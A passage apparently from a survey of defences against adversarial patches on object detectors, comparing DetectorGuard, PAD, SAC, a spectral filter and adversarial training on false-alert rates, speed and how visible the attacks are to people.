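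False alarms matter more when the defence raises an alert. With YOLOv4, *DetectorGuard* raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean Pascal VOC images, 1.6% of COCO images and 1.7% of KITTI street scenes. At ten frames per second, 1.7% would mean about ten false alerts a minute, although in real video they would probably cluster in a few scenes. If each alert handed control back to the driver, the system would be unusable without a way to combine frames. An attacker might also settle for causing alerts because, as Jing and colleagues point out, the detector is out of action while an alert lasts.

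Some defences are too slow for live use. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture in the benchmark, though it could still screen recorded footage. The full spectral filter raised Faster R-CNN's time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds, or about 18 pictures per second. A version that runs the detector only once took 23.3 milliseconds and kept 78.9 AP against the patch of Thys and colleagues, compared with 88.0 for the full filter. DetectorGuard's second network roughly doubles the time on one graphics card, from 54 to 103 milliseconds on Pascal VOC, but adds almost no time if it runs on a second card. Adversarial training doesn't slow detection, because all of its extra computation happens before deployment.

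### Obvious to people, hidden from software

Software can miss a pattern that people see at a glance. AdvTexture covers a whole garment in a loud, repeating design, yet Faster R-CNN scored 2.3 AP or less against it with each of the three older removal methods. SAC also mostly missed patches that look like a dog, which are just as visible on a shirt. Human and software detection match best on the noisy squares of the early attacks, which look odd to people and which PAD and SAC located every time in the DPatch tests.

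Software also has trouble locating changes that people cannot see, but a detector may not need to locate them to withstand them. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks that alter the whole picture too faintly for people to notice. One reduced an ordinary Faster R-CNN to 12.3 AP. The spectral filter raised this only to 18.5, because there was too little contrast for it to mark. Training on faint noise raised it to 93.3 without locating anything. Both attacks altered image files and did not use patches, but the results suggest that the attacks people are least able to notice can be among the easiest for a trained detector to withstand.
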